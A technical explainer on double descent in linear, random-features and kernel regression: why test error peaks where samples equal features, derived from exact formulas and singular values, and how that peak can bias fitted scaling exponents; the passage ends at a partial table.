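# Double descent where samples equal features, and its effect on fitted scaling exponents

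## Background: error curves, power laws and the interpolation threshold

Double descent is a pattern in a model's error on data outside its training set. As the model or the training set grows, this error falls, climbs to a peak, then falls again. The peak is near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. In linear models, the simplest case, that point is where the number of training examples equals the number of features, which are the numbers that the model computes from an input and multiplies by weights.

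Scaling studies measure the same kind of error curve. Researchers train models at several sizes, fit a formula called a power law to the errors, and use its exponent to forecast the error at sizes they have not tried. A power law only falls as size grows, so a curve with a peak does not follow one.

### Fitting n samples with p weights

A linear regression model computes p features x₁, …, xₚ from an input and predicts the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ. The features can be raw measurements or fixed nonlinear functions of them, such as powers. The model is called linear because its prediction is linear in the weights. Training fits the weights to n samples, each an input with a label y, by minimising the training error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and label. The test error is the same average over new samples from the same source.

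Labels usually contain noise, so y equals the true weighted sum plus a random amount with variance σ². No model can predict the noise in a fresh sample, so the average test error cannot fall below σ², and the part above that level is the excess error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses independent features of equal variance, for which the excess error is the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. When the true relation is not a weighted sum of the available features, the part that the features cannot express, called misspecification, affects the fit much as label noise does.

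A straight line y = a + bx is a linear model with p = 2 features, the constant 1 and x. Suppose the first sample has x = 0 and label 1, and the second has x = 1 and label 3. Exactly one line passes through both, y = 1 + 2x, so the training error is zero. Now add a third sample at x = 2 with label 4. The line predicts 5 there, and because the first two samples already fix both weights, no line passes through all three points. The least-squares fit is now y = 7/6 + 3x/2, which misses the points by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. The third point would have fallen on the original line only if its label were exactly 5, which practically never happens when the labels contain random noise.

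Fitting n samples exactly means solving n equations in p unknown weights. There are infinitely many solutions when n is less than p, one when n = p, and in general none when n is greater than p. An exact fit is called interpolation, and the point at which a model first has enough freedom to achieve it is the interpolation threshold. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare this threshold to a phase transition. Below it, no setting of the parameters fits the data. At the threshold a marginal set of solutions appears, and beyond it this set typically grows into a large connected region.

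The rule n = p assumes independent features and one output per set of weights. A network that sorts images into K classes must match K outputs per sample, so it needs roughly n × K parameters. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes and found the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. By the same count, they estimated that ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, might require a billion parameters.

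When p exceeds n, the error of the fitted model has no definite value until a rule specifies which exact fit to use. For example, if the only sample is at x = 1 with label 3, any line with a + b = 3 passes through it. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that is a = b = 1.5, with a sum of 4.5, compared with 5 for the line a = 1, b = 2. The choice is not entirely arbitrary, because gradient descent, the standard training method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, arrives at this solution if all the weights start at zero, as Nakkiran explains. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights to the training loss, approaches the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, which is why many authors call it "ridgeless". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats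 ridgeless regression as one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent.

### Sample sweeps and feature sweeps

An experimenter can cross the threshold in two ways. A sample sweep holds p fixed and increases n, and the plot of test error against n is called a learning curve. A feature sweep holds n fixed and increases p. The sample sweep starts at n < p, where many exact fits exist, and ends at n > p, where none do. The feature sweep crosses in the opposite direction.

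Nakkiran varied the number of training samples n with p = 1,000 features and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, averaging over 50 trials. The test error fell at first, then rose to a peak at n = 1,000, and fell from then on. Over a range of training-set sizes below 1,000, more data therefore made the model worse. His explanation is that at n = p the only exact fit has to reproduce the noise along with the signal, which takes very large weights.

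In the best-known feature sweep, Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with random Fourier features, which are waves of randomly chosen frequency computed from the pixels. Each class had its own set of weights, so the threshold stayed at p = n = 10,000. Below the threshold, the test error followed the textbook U shape, falling while extra features captured real structure and rising once they began to fit chance patterns in the sample. At p = n the classifier had no predictive ability. Past that point the error dropped quickly and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U.

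A peak can occur without random labels. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, sampled the smooth function tanh(10x) at 51 equally spaced points, with no noise, and fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 100. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, one for each sample, and at that degree the largest error passed 10⁷, although the function's values lie between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals tanh(10x), so the large error here comes from misspecification. The second descent was modest. The error fell between degrees 50 and 58 but did not go to zero as the degree kept rising.

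Sweeps over n and sweeps over p are both slices through a single surface, the test error as a function of n and p. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, plot this surface for a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of points in up to 100 dimensions. A ridge of high error runs across the surface near n = p, and a sweep in either direction crosses it. This is why theorists usually work with the ratio of n to p, and why a result about one kind of sweep often carries over to the other. The correspondence is limited because changing p, unlike changing n, also changes what the model can express.

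### From "peaking" to "double descent"

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to experiments that Vallet and two co-workers published in 1989. They varied the number of training samples on artificial data, using classifiers trained by the minimum-norm method, then known as the pseudo-inverse solution. A second paper from that year, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989), related the poor test performance to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training data's covariance matrix, an idea that later theory made exact.

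Physicists using statistical mechanics to study learning took up the problem next. According to Loog and colleagues, Opper and co-workers gave the first theoretical result in 1990, showing that as the number of features goes to infinity, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as n/p moves away from 1 in either direction. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, instead dates the phenomenon to "at least" a 1989 paper by Opper's group, though he says he is not trying to assign priority. Vallet's experiments seem the safer starting point.

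In pattern recognition the effect was called "peaking". Duin, Raudys and Skurichina studied it in the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, a classifier equivalent to minimum-norm regression on the class labels. *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* describes the entire sample-sweep curve, with its first minimum, its maximum where the training size equals the dimensionality, and its second fall. Skurichina and Duin had found by 1998 that adding features made of random numbers can improve a classifier with n = p, because the extra features move p away from n. In 2000 Duin published feature sweeps on real data that look much like the modern ones.

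Viering and Loog point out that "peaking", also known as the Hughes phenomenon, had a different meaning in the older literature, where it meant that adding features with n fixed can eventually make a classifier worse. That describes the ordinary U-shaped curve and does not imply a second descent.

Belkin and colleagues introduced the term "double descent" in the paper quoted above, whose journal version appeared in 2019. They also reported the pattern in small neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees, and so presented it as a general fact about learning, whereas earlier authors had seen it as a quirk of one classifier. They suggested that statisticians might have overlooked it because classical work on linear models used a small, fixed set of features, and work on richer models nearly always added some form of regularisation, which flattens the peak. Loog and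 colleagues wrote to the journal to say that it had not been overlooked. Some researchers still don't know about the older work. In 2026 Trefethen asked whether anyone had joined the two halves of the curve before 2019, although Duin had already done so for classifiers.

In newer terminology, double descent is "sample-wise" when it appears as the number of samples varies and "model-wise" when it appears as model size varies. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) uses "peaking" and "sample-wise double descent" as synonyms.

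### Power laws and what people do with the exponent

A power law for a sample sweep has the form

error = A n^(−c),

with A and c positive. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log A − c log n, so the curve becomes a straight line of slope −c when both axes are logarithmic. The number c is the scaling exponent. With c = 0.5, four times the data halves the error; with c = 0.1, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the data. For a feature sweep p takes the place of n, and many studies use the amount of computation instead.

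Small differences in the exponent c greatly change how much data is needed to reduce the error. Viering and Loog cite measurements by Hestness and colleagues on neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data when c is 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much when c is 0.07.

Real error rarely heads for zero, because label noise remains however much data one collects. The three-parameter form adds a floor E:

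error = A n^(−c) + E.

This curve bends on log-log axes and eventually goes flat. The bend can be described by the local exponent, which is minus the slope of log error against log n at a given point. For a pure power law, the local exponent equals c everywhere. With a floor, it equals c times the share of the error that lies above the floor. With A = 1, c = 0.5 and E = 0.01, the local exponent is about 0.45 at n = 100, 0.25 at n = 10,000 and below 0.05 at n = 1,000,000, although c is constant. On a curve with double descent, the local exponent turns negative on the climb to the peak, which neither formula allows.

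To estimate c, researchers choose a fitting window, the range of sizes to include in the fit. They either run ordinary least squares on the logarithms, which suits the two-parameter form, or fit the original values with a nonlinear routine. Power laws are popular, but how well they describe measured curves is not fully settled. Viering and Loog find that studies comparing several formulas often favour the power law with a floor. But in one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, 86 curves matched some simple formula well. An exponential with a floor fitted 64 of those best, and the power law with a floor fitted 13 best. Viering and Loog also complain that the early deep-learning papers seldom tested any alternative, and conclude that the power law is no more than "a good candidate".

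The most direct use of an exponent is extrapolation. Someone who has labelled 5,000 medical records can fit a curve to the error at smaller sample sizes, estimate the error at 50,000, and decide whether the extra labelling is worth the cost. Viering and Loog list applications of this kind in medicine and machine translation, along with methods for stopping unpromising training runs early.

Fitted exponents are also used to divide a training budget between data and parameters. Suppose the error is A n^(−a) + B p^(−b) + E, where n is the number of samples and p the number of parameters, and suppose training compute C is proportional to n × p. Substituting n = C/p and minimizing over p shows that the best p grows as C^(a/(a+b)) and the best n as C^(b/(a+b)). If both exponents are 0.3, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the data and ten times the parameters. If a faulty fit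 gives a = 0.6 instead, the result is about 22 times the parameters and fewer than five times the data.

The fits behind such decisions often use only a few sizes, and the fitting procedure does not exclude sizes near n = p. The question is how far the peak at the interpolation threshold can shift a fitted scaling exponent, and whether the scaling studies people rely on come close enough to the peak for the shift to matter.

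## Exact theory for linear regression: why the error peaks at n = p

When the features are independent normal random numbers, the average excess error of linear regression has an exact formula for every n and p. The formula gives the height and width of the peak, both of which are needed to estimate how the peak affects a fitted exponent.

Suppose each of the p features has mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is the weighted sum of the features with true weights b, plus normal noise. From here on s² stands for the noise variance, so that σ can stand for singular values. Stack the n training inputs as the rows of an n × p table X, the data matrix, and collect the labels in y and the noise values in e, so that y = Xb + e. Let w be the fitted weights, using the minimum-norm solution when n is less than p. The average excess error |w − b|² is then

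s² p/(n − p − 1) when n ≥ p + 2,

|b|² (1 − n/p) + s² n/(p − n − 1) when n ≤ p − 2,

and infinite when n is p − 1, p or p + 1. Here |b|² is the sum of the squared true weights, which is also the variance of the labels before noise. Breiman and Freedman worked out the case of more samples than features in 1983. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, added the case of fewer.

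### Deriving the formulas

With more samples than features, least squares gives w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Substituting y = Xb + e returns b exactly, plus an error:

w − b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe.

Above the threshold, all the excess error comes from the noise, and the size of the true weights does not affect it. Averaging |w − b|² over the noise gives s² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

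Statisticians call XᵀX a Wishart matrix and (XᵀX)⁻¹ an inverse Wishart matrix. Column j of X lists the values of feature j across the n samples. The jth diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is 1 divided by the squared length of what remains of column j after subtracting its best approximation by a weighted sum of the other p − 1 columns. A feature that the others nearly reproduce therefore gets a very uncertain weight. Column j has n independent normal entries, and the subtraction removes p − 1 directions, so the squared length is a sum of k = n − p + 1 squared standard normal numbers, known as a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom.

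A chi-squared variable u with k degrees of freedom has mean k, but the mean of 1/u is 1/(k − 2), which is larger than 1/k because occasional small values of u have very large reciprocals. The density of u is proportional to u^(k/2 − 1) e^(−u/2), so the mean of 1/u is the integral of u^(k/2 − 2) e^(−u/2) divided by the integral of u^(k/2 − 1) e^(−u/2). This ratio equals 1/(k − 2) when k > 2. For k = 1 or 2, the first integral diverges at u = 0. With k = n − p + 1, each diagonal entry averages 1/(n − p − 1), so the sum of the p entries averages p/(n − p − 1).

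With fewer samples than features, the minimum-norm solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This is a combination of the training inputs, so it cannot leave the n-dimensional space that they span. Write Pb for the part of b inside that space. Then

w − b = −(b − Pb) + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e.

The missed signal b − Pb is perpendicular to the span and the noise part lies inside it, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. The normal inputs have no preferred direction, so the span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space. On average it contains a fraction n/p of |b|², and the fit misses |b|²(1 − n/p). The squared length of the noise part averages s² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. By the earlier calculation with rows and columns exchanged, this trace is the sum of n diagonal entries that average 1/(p − n − 1).

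Misspecification acts like extra label noise. Suppose the labels also depend on features that the model lacks, and that these contribute variance m². Belkin and colleagues show that if the missing features are independent of the included ones, s² + m² replaces s² in both noise terms, and the excess error gains a constant m² that no fit can remove.

This effect can dominate in a feature sweep. Belkin and colleagues plot a case with n = 40 samples, 100 relevant features, |b|² = 1 and s² = 0.04, in which the model uses p features chosen at random. At p = 38 their formula gives an average test error of 0.66 × 39, or about 26. Omitted features account for 0.62 of the 0.66, and label noise for the other 0.04. With all 100 features the error is 0.67, lower than for any model with p ≤ n. The error rises from the first feature, so there is no first descent. When Belkin and colleagues instead add the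 most important features first, the best model has no more features than samples.

Authors split the same total error into bias and variance in different ways, which has caused some confusion but does not affect the height of the peak. Nakkiran counts only the error of the average fit, |b|²(1 − n/p)², as bias, and counts the rest of the missed signal as variance because it changes from one training set to the next. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, hold X fixed and call all of |b|²(1 − n/p) bias, as does *From Approximation to Emergence*. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, finds that bias also becomes infinite at the threshold. His features are random weighted sums of the inputs, and he defines bias as the error that remains without label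 noise, so it includes the effect of misspecification. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, use the textbook definitions and find that only the variance diverges. They describe the noise-free case as a model that mistakes signal for noise.

### A worked example, and why more data can hurt

Take p = 100 features, s² = 1 and |b|² = 10. The formulas give these averages:

| n | Missed signal | Noise | Excess error |
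|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.02 | 6.02 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

From n = 89 to n = 111, the trained model's excess error is at least 10, which is the excess error of a model that predicts zero for every input.

The peak is also wide. Textbooks usually give the noise error as s² p/n, which approximates the exact formula when n is much larger than p. At n = 200 the exact value is twice the textbook value, and at n = 1,000 it is 11% higher. A scaling study could therefore exclude every sample size that looks like part of a peak and still include errors that the peak has raised.

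The model is worse at n = 90 than at n = 50, despite having more data. Each sample adds one direction to the span of the training inputs, which reduces the missed signal by |b|²/p = 0.1. It also increases the noise error, by 0.04 for the 51st sample, 0.11 for the 69th and 1.4 for the 91st. The error therefore falls to 5.39 at n = 68, then climbs, and does not drop below 5.39 again until n = 120.

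Nakkiran derives how one extra sample changes the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which scales the error from label noise, for any training set with n < p. The trace always rises, by at least 1 divided by the squared length of the part of the new input outside the span of the old ones. That squared length averages p − n, so the increase grows quickly as n approaches p. When n > p, the fit no longer reproduces every label exactly. A new sample then adds information about directions that the earlier samples already cover, and the noise begins to average out.

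The point where the error starts to climb depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, |b|²/s². In the large-n limit of Hastie and colleagues, the error is lowest before the peak at n/p = 1 − 1/√(|b|²/s²). In Nakkiran's simulation, with p = 1,000 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, that is about n = 900. When the ratio is 1 or less, every added sample up to n = p increases the error, and the fit is worse than predicting zero throughout that range. The harm comes from the minimum-norm fit. A well-chosen ridge penalty avoids it, so the extra data can still be useful.

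### Dividing by small singular values

The formulas give only the size of the noise error, but the singular value decomposition of the training inputs shows which part of the data produces it. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in feature space, each with a singular value σᵣ, where σᵣ² is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along vᵣ. If σᵣ is small, the training inputs hardly vary in that direction. Each vᵣ is paired with a vector uᵣ that has one entry for each of the n samples.

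To find the weight along vᵣ, the fit divides by σᵣ. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, write the resulting error in the prediction for a test input x as a sum over the non-zero singular values:

Σ (1/σᵣ) (x·vᵣ) (uᵣ·e).

Below the threshold, the missed signal adds to this. Squaring the sum and averaging over test inputs and noise gives s² Σ 1/σᵣ², the trace from the derivation above.

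The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, determines how small the singular values get. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) states it for n and p growing together with p/n fixed at c. The values σᵣ²/n fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)², apart from exact zeros when p exceeds n. The lower edge reaches zero only at c = 1. For finite sizes, this puts the smallest non-zero singular value near |√n − √p|. With p = 100, that is 21.6 at n = 1,000, 4.1 at n = 200 and 0.5 at n = 110, so the fit multiplies the noise in the weakest direction by about 0.05, 0.24 and 2.

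The same theory provides a check on the exact formula. At zero penalty and c < 1, the equation behind the law reduces to (1 − c)m = 1, where m is the average of n/σᵣ². The noise error is then s² c m = s² p/(n − p), which differs from the exact result only in lacking the −1 in the denominator.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the smallest singular value is lowest at n = p by adding samples one at a time. The first sample covers one direction of variation. The second is unlikely to be perpendicular to the first, so only part of it is new. Once p − 1 directions are covered, almost all of the next sample lies in directions already covered.

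A simplified example from Nakkiran shows how abruptly the smallest singular value drops at n = p. With p = 100, suppose the first 99 samples are perpendicular to one another and each has length 10, the typical length of a normal input with 100 features. All 99 singular values equal 10. The 100th sample also has length about 10, but only about 1 of its squared length of 100 lies in the one direction the earlier samples don't cover. Adding it creates a singular value of roughly 0.7 or less. The drop is smaller in real data because the earlier samples are not perpendicular and the smallest singular value is already low. Samples after the 100th add variation in every direction, so the smallest singular value rises again.

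These results do not rely on the normal distribution. Liao and Mahoney note that the limits depend only on the mean and variance of the entries of X, provided that the entries are independent and not too heavy-tailed. For n > p, Hastie and colleagues show that the noise error has the limit s² p/(n − p) even when the features are correlated and have unequal variances, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible mixing or rescaling of the features. For n < p, the error depends on the spectrum of the feature covariance and on how b lines up with the high-variance directions.

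### Three conditions for a peak

Each term in the sum is a product of three factors, so a large error requires all three to be large in the same direction vᵣ. The training inputs must vary slightly along vᵣ, but not by exactly zero. The test input must have a sizeable component along vᵣ, and a residual from noise or misspecification must project onto the matching pattern uᵣ. The fitted weight along vᵣ is then badly wrong, and the prediction error is that weight error multiplied by the test input's component.

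Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on three public data sets, covering house prices in California, diabetes patients and life expectancy by country. Ordinary linear regression gave a sharp peak at n = p on each. They then removed one factor at a time:

- To remove small singular values, they set every σᵣ below a cutoff to zero. The peak shrank or vanished, depending on the cutoff.
- To stop test inputs from reaching the weak directions, they projected them onto the directions with the largest singular values. Again the peak shrank or vanished.
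- To remove the residual, they fitted a linear model to the entire data set and replaced every label with its prediction, which made the labels exactly linear in the features. The peak disappeared.

The web version, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, also includes an experiment that enlarges the peak. Shifting the residuals of the training labels towards the patterns uᵣ with the smallest singular values left the training error unchanged and raised the test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Since the peak can be both removed and enlarged as the account predicts, the causal claim looks solid for linear models.

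A problem from engineering gives similar results with a different kind of data matrix. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed sea surface temperature maps of 44,219 grid points each from a few sensors. They described each map as a combination of 100 fixed patterns and estimated the coefficients by least squares, so the patterns correspond to features and the sensor readings to samples. They ran all 16 combinations of four choices: careful or random sensor placement, original maps or maps reduced to exactly 100 patterns, noisy or noise-free readings, and a fit with or without a ridge-type penalty.

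The penalty removed the peak in every case. Without it, a peak appeared whenever the readings contained noise or patterns beyond the first 100. The peak was usually near 100 sensors, but in two combinations it appeared with fewer sensors. When the readings contained neither noise nor extra patterns, 100 sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Klishin and colleagues describe the peak as a "pathological signal" entering an "amplifier". They say that using as many sensors as patterns, which is common in their field, is the worst possible choice, and find that using fewer sensors with a penalty gives lower error.

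Two of the three conditions almost always hold in practice, because test inputs from the same source as the training inputs have components in every direction and real labels nearly always leave some residual. The singular values, which depend on n/p, therefore determine where the peak occurs, and the residual determines its height. In the worked example, cutting s² from 1 to 0.01 lowers the error at n = 110 from 11.1 to 0.11, and a peak that small is easy to miss in a coarse sweep.

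### Infinite on average, finite in every run

At n = p the average error is infinite. Removing the other columns from column j leaves a single standard normal number g, and the error in weight j is s·h/|g|, where h is another independent standard normal number. This ratio h/|g| follows the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its square has no finite mean. With s = 1, a given weight differs from its true value by more than 1 half of the time, by more than 10 about 6% of the time and by more than 100 about 0.6% of the time. The error is finite in every run because g is never exactly zero, but g is close to zero often enough that the average over runs does not converge.

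For a square matrix with p = 100, the median of the smallest singular value is about 0.054. Noise in that direction then contributes on average 1/0.054², or about 340, so a typical run has an excess error in the hundreds. The average over many runs is not very informative, because a few extreme runs dominate it and doubling the number of runs roughly doubles the average. The height of a plotted peak at n = p therefore depends on how many runs the experimenter averaged, a problem that plotting the median avoids.

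The expected error is also infinite at n = p ± 1, though the average over runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. At n = p ± 2 and p ± 3, the expected error is finite but its variance is infinite, so repeated experiments can disagree widely. Single runs become dependable farther from the threshold. Belkin and colleagues prove that when n and p are large and their ratio stays away from 1, the error of one run is close to its expected value with high probability. A power-law fit that includes a size within three samples of the threshold therefore relies on an error value that another set of trials might not reproduce.

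### Redundant features move the peak to the rank

When some features are weighted sums of others, the error peaks where n equals the rank r rather than p. The rank is the number of features left after dropping those that the remaining ones can reproduce exactly. If 50 of the 100 features are copies of the other 50, the data matrix has at most 50 non-zero singular values, so the model can fit 50 samples exactly but generally not 51. The peak is therefore at n = 50. At n = 100, where counting the weights would place the peak, the noise error is only 50/49, or about 1.02, when s² = 1.

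Hastie and colleagues remark that when only some eigenvalues of the feature covariance are non-zero, their number can take the place of p. Bach reaches the same conclusion using the degrees of freedom, which count the directions a ridge fit effectively uses and equal the rank of the covariance when the penalty is zero. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, derive a lower bound on test error for a much broader class of models. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In linear regression that matrix is proportional to XᵀX, so the bound again depends on the smallest non-zero singular value of X.

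The random features that Skurichina and Duin added to their classifier were "redundant" in a different sense, because they were useless for predicting the label. They were not weighted sums of the existing features, so they raised the rank and moved the threshold, which copies of existing features would not have done.

Exact redundancy is common in real tabular data. If a table codes a categorical variable with one 0/1 column per category, those columns always add up to 1, so their sum duplicates the constant feature. With ten such variables and a constant, the rank of the feature matrix is at least ten less than its number of columns.

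Near-redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose 50 features have variance 1 and another 50, independent of them, have variance 0.000001. The rank is 100, and because the formula for n > p does not depend on the variances, the noise error still becomes infinite at n = 100. But the 50 faint features also act like a very weak ridge penalty on the others, so a second peak, tall but finite, appears near n = 50. Many least-squares routines treat singular values below a cutoff as zero, and if the cutoff removes the faint directions, only the peak at 50 remains. Predicting where a peak will appear in measured data therefore requires the features' spectrum and the software's cutoff as well as the number of features.

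## Theory for random features and kernels: when the peak appears and when it does not

The exact formulas for linear regression assume that features are independent and, mostly, that they have equal variance. Practical models usually compute their features as nonlinear functions of the same inputs, so a few directions carry most of the variance, and some models have infinitely many features. One formula covers all these cases, and it gives a peak at n = p whenever p is finite and there is noise or misspecification to amplify. When there are infinitely many features and their covariance eigenvalues fall as a power law, it gives no peak, and interpolation only multiplies the error by a constant.

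### Random features and kernels

A random-features model takes an input x with d coordinates and computes p features from it. Feature j is φ(wⱼ·x/√d), where φ is a fixed nonlinear activation function and wⱼ is a random vector drawn once before training. Training adjusts only the p weights that combine the features into a prediction. The model is therefore a neural network with one hidden layer and a frozen first layer, and it is linear in its trainable weights. It also allows p to be chosen independently of d, which are equal in linear regression on raw inputs.

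Kernel regression is the limit of infinitely many features. The minimum-norm fit uses the features only through the average product

K(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ φ(wⱼ·x/√d) φ(wⱼ·x′/√d),

which is called the kernel and measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input x is c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and the coefficients c₁, …, cₙ make the model match the n labels. The calculation has n unknowns for any p, so p can go to infinity. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain, the average over random features then converges to its expected value, and the limit is ridge regression with a fixed kernel.

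Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on a list of uncorrelated features, usually infinite. The variances of these features, e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ …, are the kernel's eigenvalues, which make up its spectrum. From here on, e denotes these eigenvalues, not noise.

### The peak in a random-features model

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculate the test error of the random-features model in the limit where n, p and d grow together with fixed ratios. Their inputs and random vectors are uniform on a sphere. The target is a linear function of the input, optionally with a random nonlinear function and label noise added. They fit the weights with a ridge penalty and shrink the penalty to zero after taking the limit. They conjecture that this gives the error of the minimum-norm fit.

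As the penalty goes to zero, the error at n = p becomes infinite for every ratio of n to d. This happens even when the labels are a noiseless linear function of the input, a case in which linear regression on the inputs themselves has no peak. A finite number of random nonlinear features cannot reproduce a linear function exactly, so the model is misspecified. This matters in practice because, as Mei and Montanari note, many machine-learning tasks have almost no label noise.

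The nonlinear part of the target raises the peak. When n and p are both proportional to d, the model can learn only the linear part. The variance of the nonlinear part enters the error formula just as the variance of missing features does in linear regression. Mei and Montanari checked this with n = 300 and d = 100 on three targets, each with a linear part of variance 1. One had label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two had no noise but a nonlinear part of variance 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincided.

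Past the threshold, the error falls with every added feature and is lowest in the limit p → ∞. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. However, when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value and p is very large, the best penalty is zero. Mei and Montanari attribute this to "self-induced" regularisation: the nonlinear part of the features adds roughly the same amount to each diagonal entry of the matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ), much as a ridge penalty does.

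The peak can appear even when inputs come from different distributions. In *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, Dabo and Bigot (2026) simulated ten classes of normally distributed inputs, giving each class the pixel variances of one handwritten digit. With n = 300 and a cubic activation function, the error peaked near p = n, and the peak sharpened as the penalty approached zero. The simulated pixels were independent of one another, unlike those in real images.

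### The effective ridge and the factor 1/(1 − g)

For a general spectrum, the theory replaces the random training set with a single number k, the effective ridge. With no explicit penalty and n < p, it is the solution of

n = Σ eᵢ/(eᵢ + k).

The right-hand side falls steadily from p to 0 as k increases from zero, so there is exactly one solution. On average, the fit recovers a fraction tᵢ = eᵢ/(eᵢ + k) of the true weight along direction i. This fraction is near 1 for directions with eᵢ far above k, which the fit learns, and near 0 for those with eᵢ far below k. The fractions sum to n, so n samples are enough to learn n directions in total, with partly learned directions counting as fractions.

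Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the minimum-norm fit has the same error as ridge regression with penalty k in a simpler problem, where the learner observes each weight directly, with some noise. The test error T, including label noise, then has three parts:

- The missed signal is M = Σ vᵢ(1 − tᵢ)², where vᵢ is the variance that direction i contributes to the labels.
- The label noise in the test sample is s².
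- The noise in the fitted weights contributes gT, where g = (1/n) Σ tᵢ².

The last part is proportional to T because anything the model fails to predict acts as noise during training, and the fit absorbs a share g of it into the weights. Solving T = M + s² + gT gives

T = (M + s²)/(1 − g).

Subtracting s² leaves the excess error, (M + g s²)/(1 − g). *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives the same result from random matrix theory and finds close agreement with simulations.

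We can check this result in the case where all p eigenvalues are 1. If n < p, then p/(1 + k) = n, so k = p/n − 1, every tᵢ is n/p, and g = n/p. If n > p, the effective ridge is zero, every tᵢ is 1, and g = p/n. Both cases reproduce the exact formulas for linear regression, except that the exact formulas have an extra −1 in their denominators.

The peak follows for any finite spectrum. Because the tᵢ add up to n,

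1 − g = (1/n) Σ tᵢ(1 − tᵢ).

Each term is at most 1 − tᵢ, and these p quantities add up to p − n. So 1 − g is at most (p − n)/n, and the factor 1/(1 − g) is at least n/(p − n), whatever the eigenvalues are. With p = 1,000 and n = 990, it is at least 99. If the features can express the target and there is no noise, the error still does not peak, because M shrinks as the square of the gap p − n while the factor grows only as 1/(p − n). Any noise or misspecification adds a constant to M, and the factor multiplies that constant, so the error grows without limit as p approaches n.

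Each term tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) in the formula for 1 − g is zero when the fit has learned direction i fully or not at all, and largest when the direction is half learned. The factor is therefore large when few directions are partly learned, and at n = p none are.

The formula is exact only in a limit, and its derivation assumes that the features behave like correlated normal variables. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give conditions under which the formula stays accurate for infinite p. But for kernels, Atanasov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the penalty can go to zero before p goes to infinity, and they cite low-dimensional problems in which the theory fails.

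### Infinitely many features with a power-law spectrum

Suppose now that p is infinite and eᵢ = i^(−(1+a)) with a > 0, so that the eigenvalues have a finite sum. Then tᵢ = 1/(1 + k i^(1+a)). Treating i as continuous and differentiating gives

t(1 − t) = −(i/(1 + a)) dt/di.

Integrating the right-hand side by parts over all i gives 1/(1 + a) times the integral of t, which is n. The sum of tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) is therefore n/(1 + a). Dividing by n,

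1 − g = 1/(1 + a), so g = a/(1 + a) and 1/(1 − g) = 1 + a.

This result does not depend on the sample size n. As n grows, the boundary between learned and unlearned directions moves down the spectrum, but the share of partly learned directions stays the same because a power law has the same shape at every scale. Since the spectrum has no last eigenvalue, no n is large enough to learn every direction.

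To show the effect of a finite p, the table gives the factor 1/(1 − g) for a = 1, where the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, both for the infinite spectrum and for the same spectrum cut off after 1,000 features.

| n | Infinite spectrum | First 1,000 features only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.08 |
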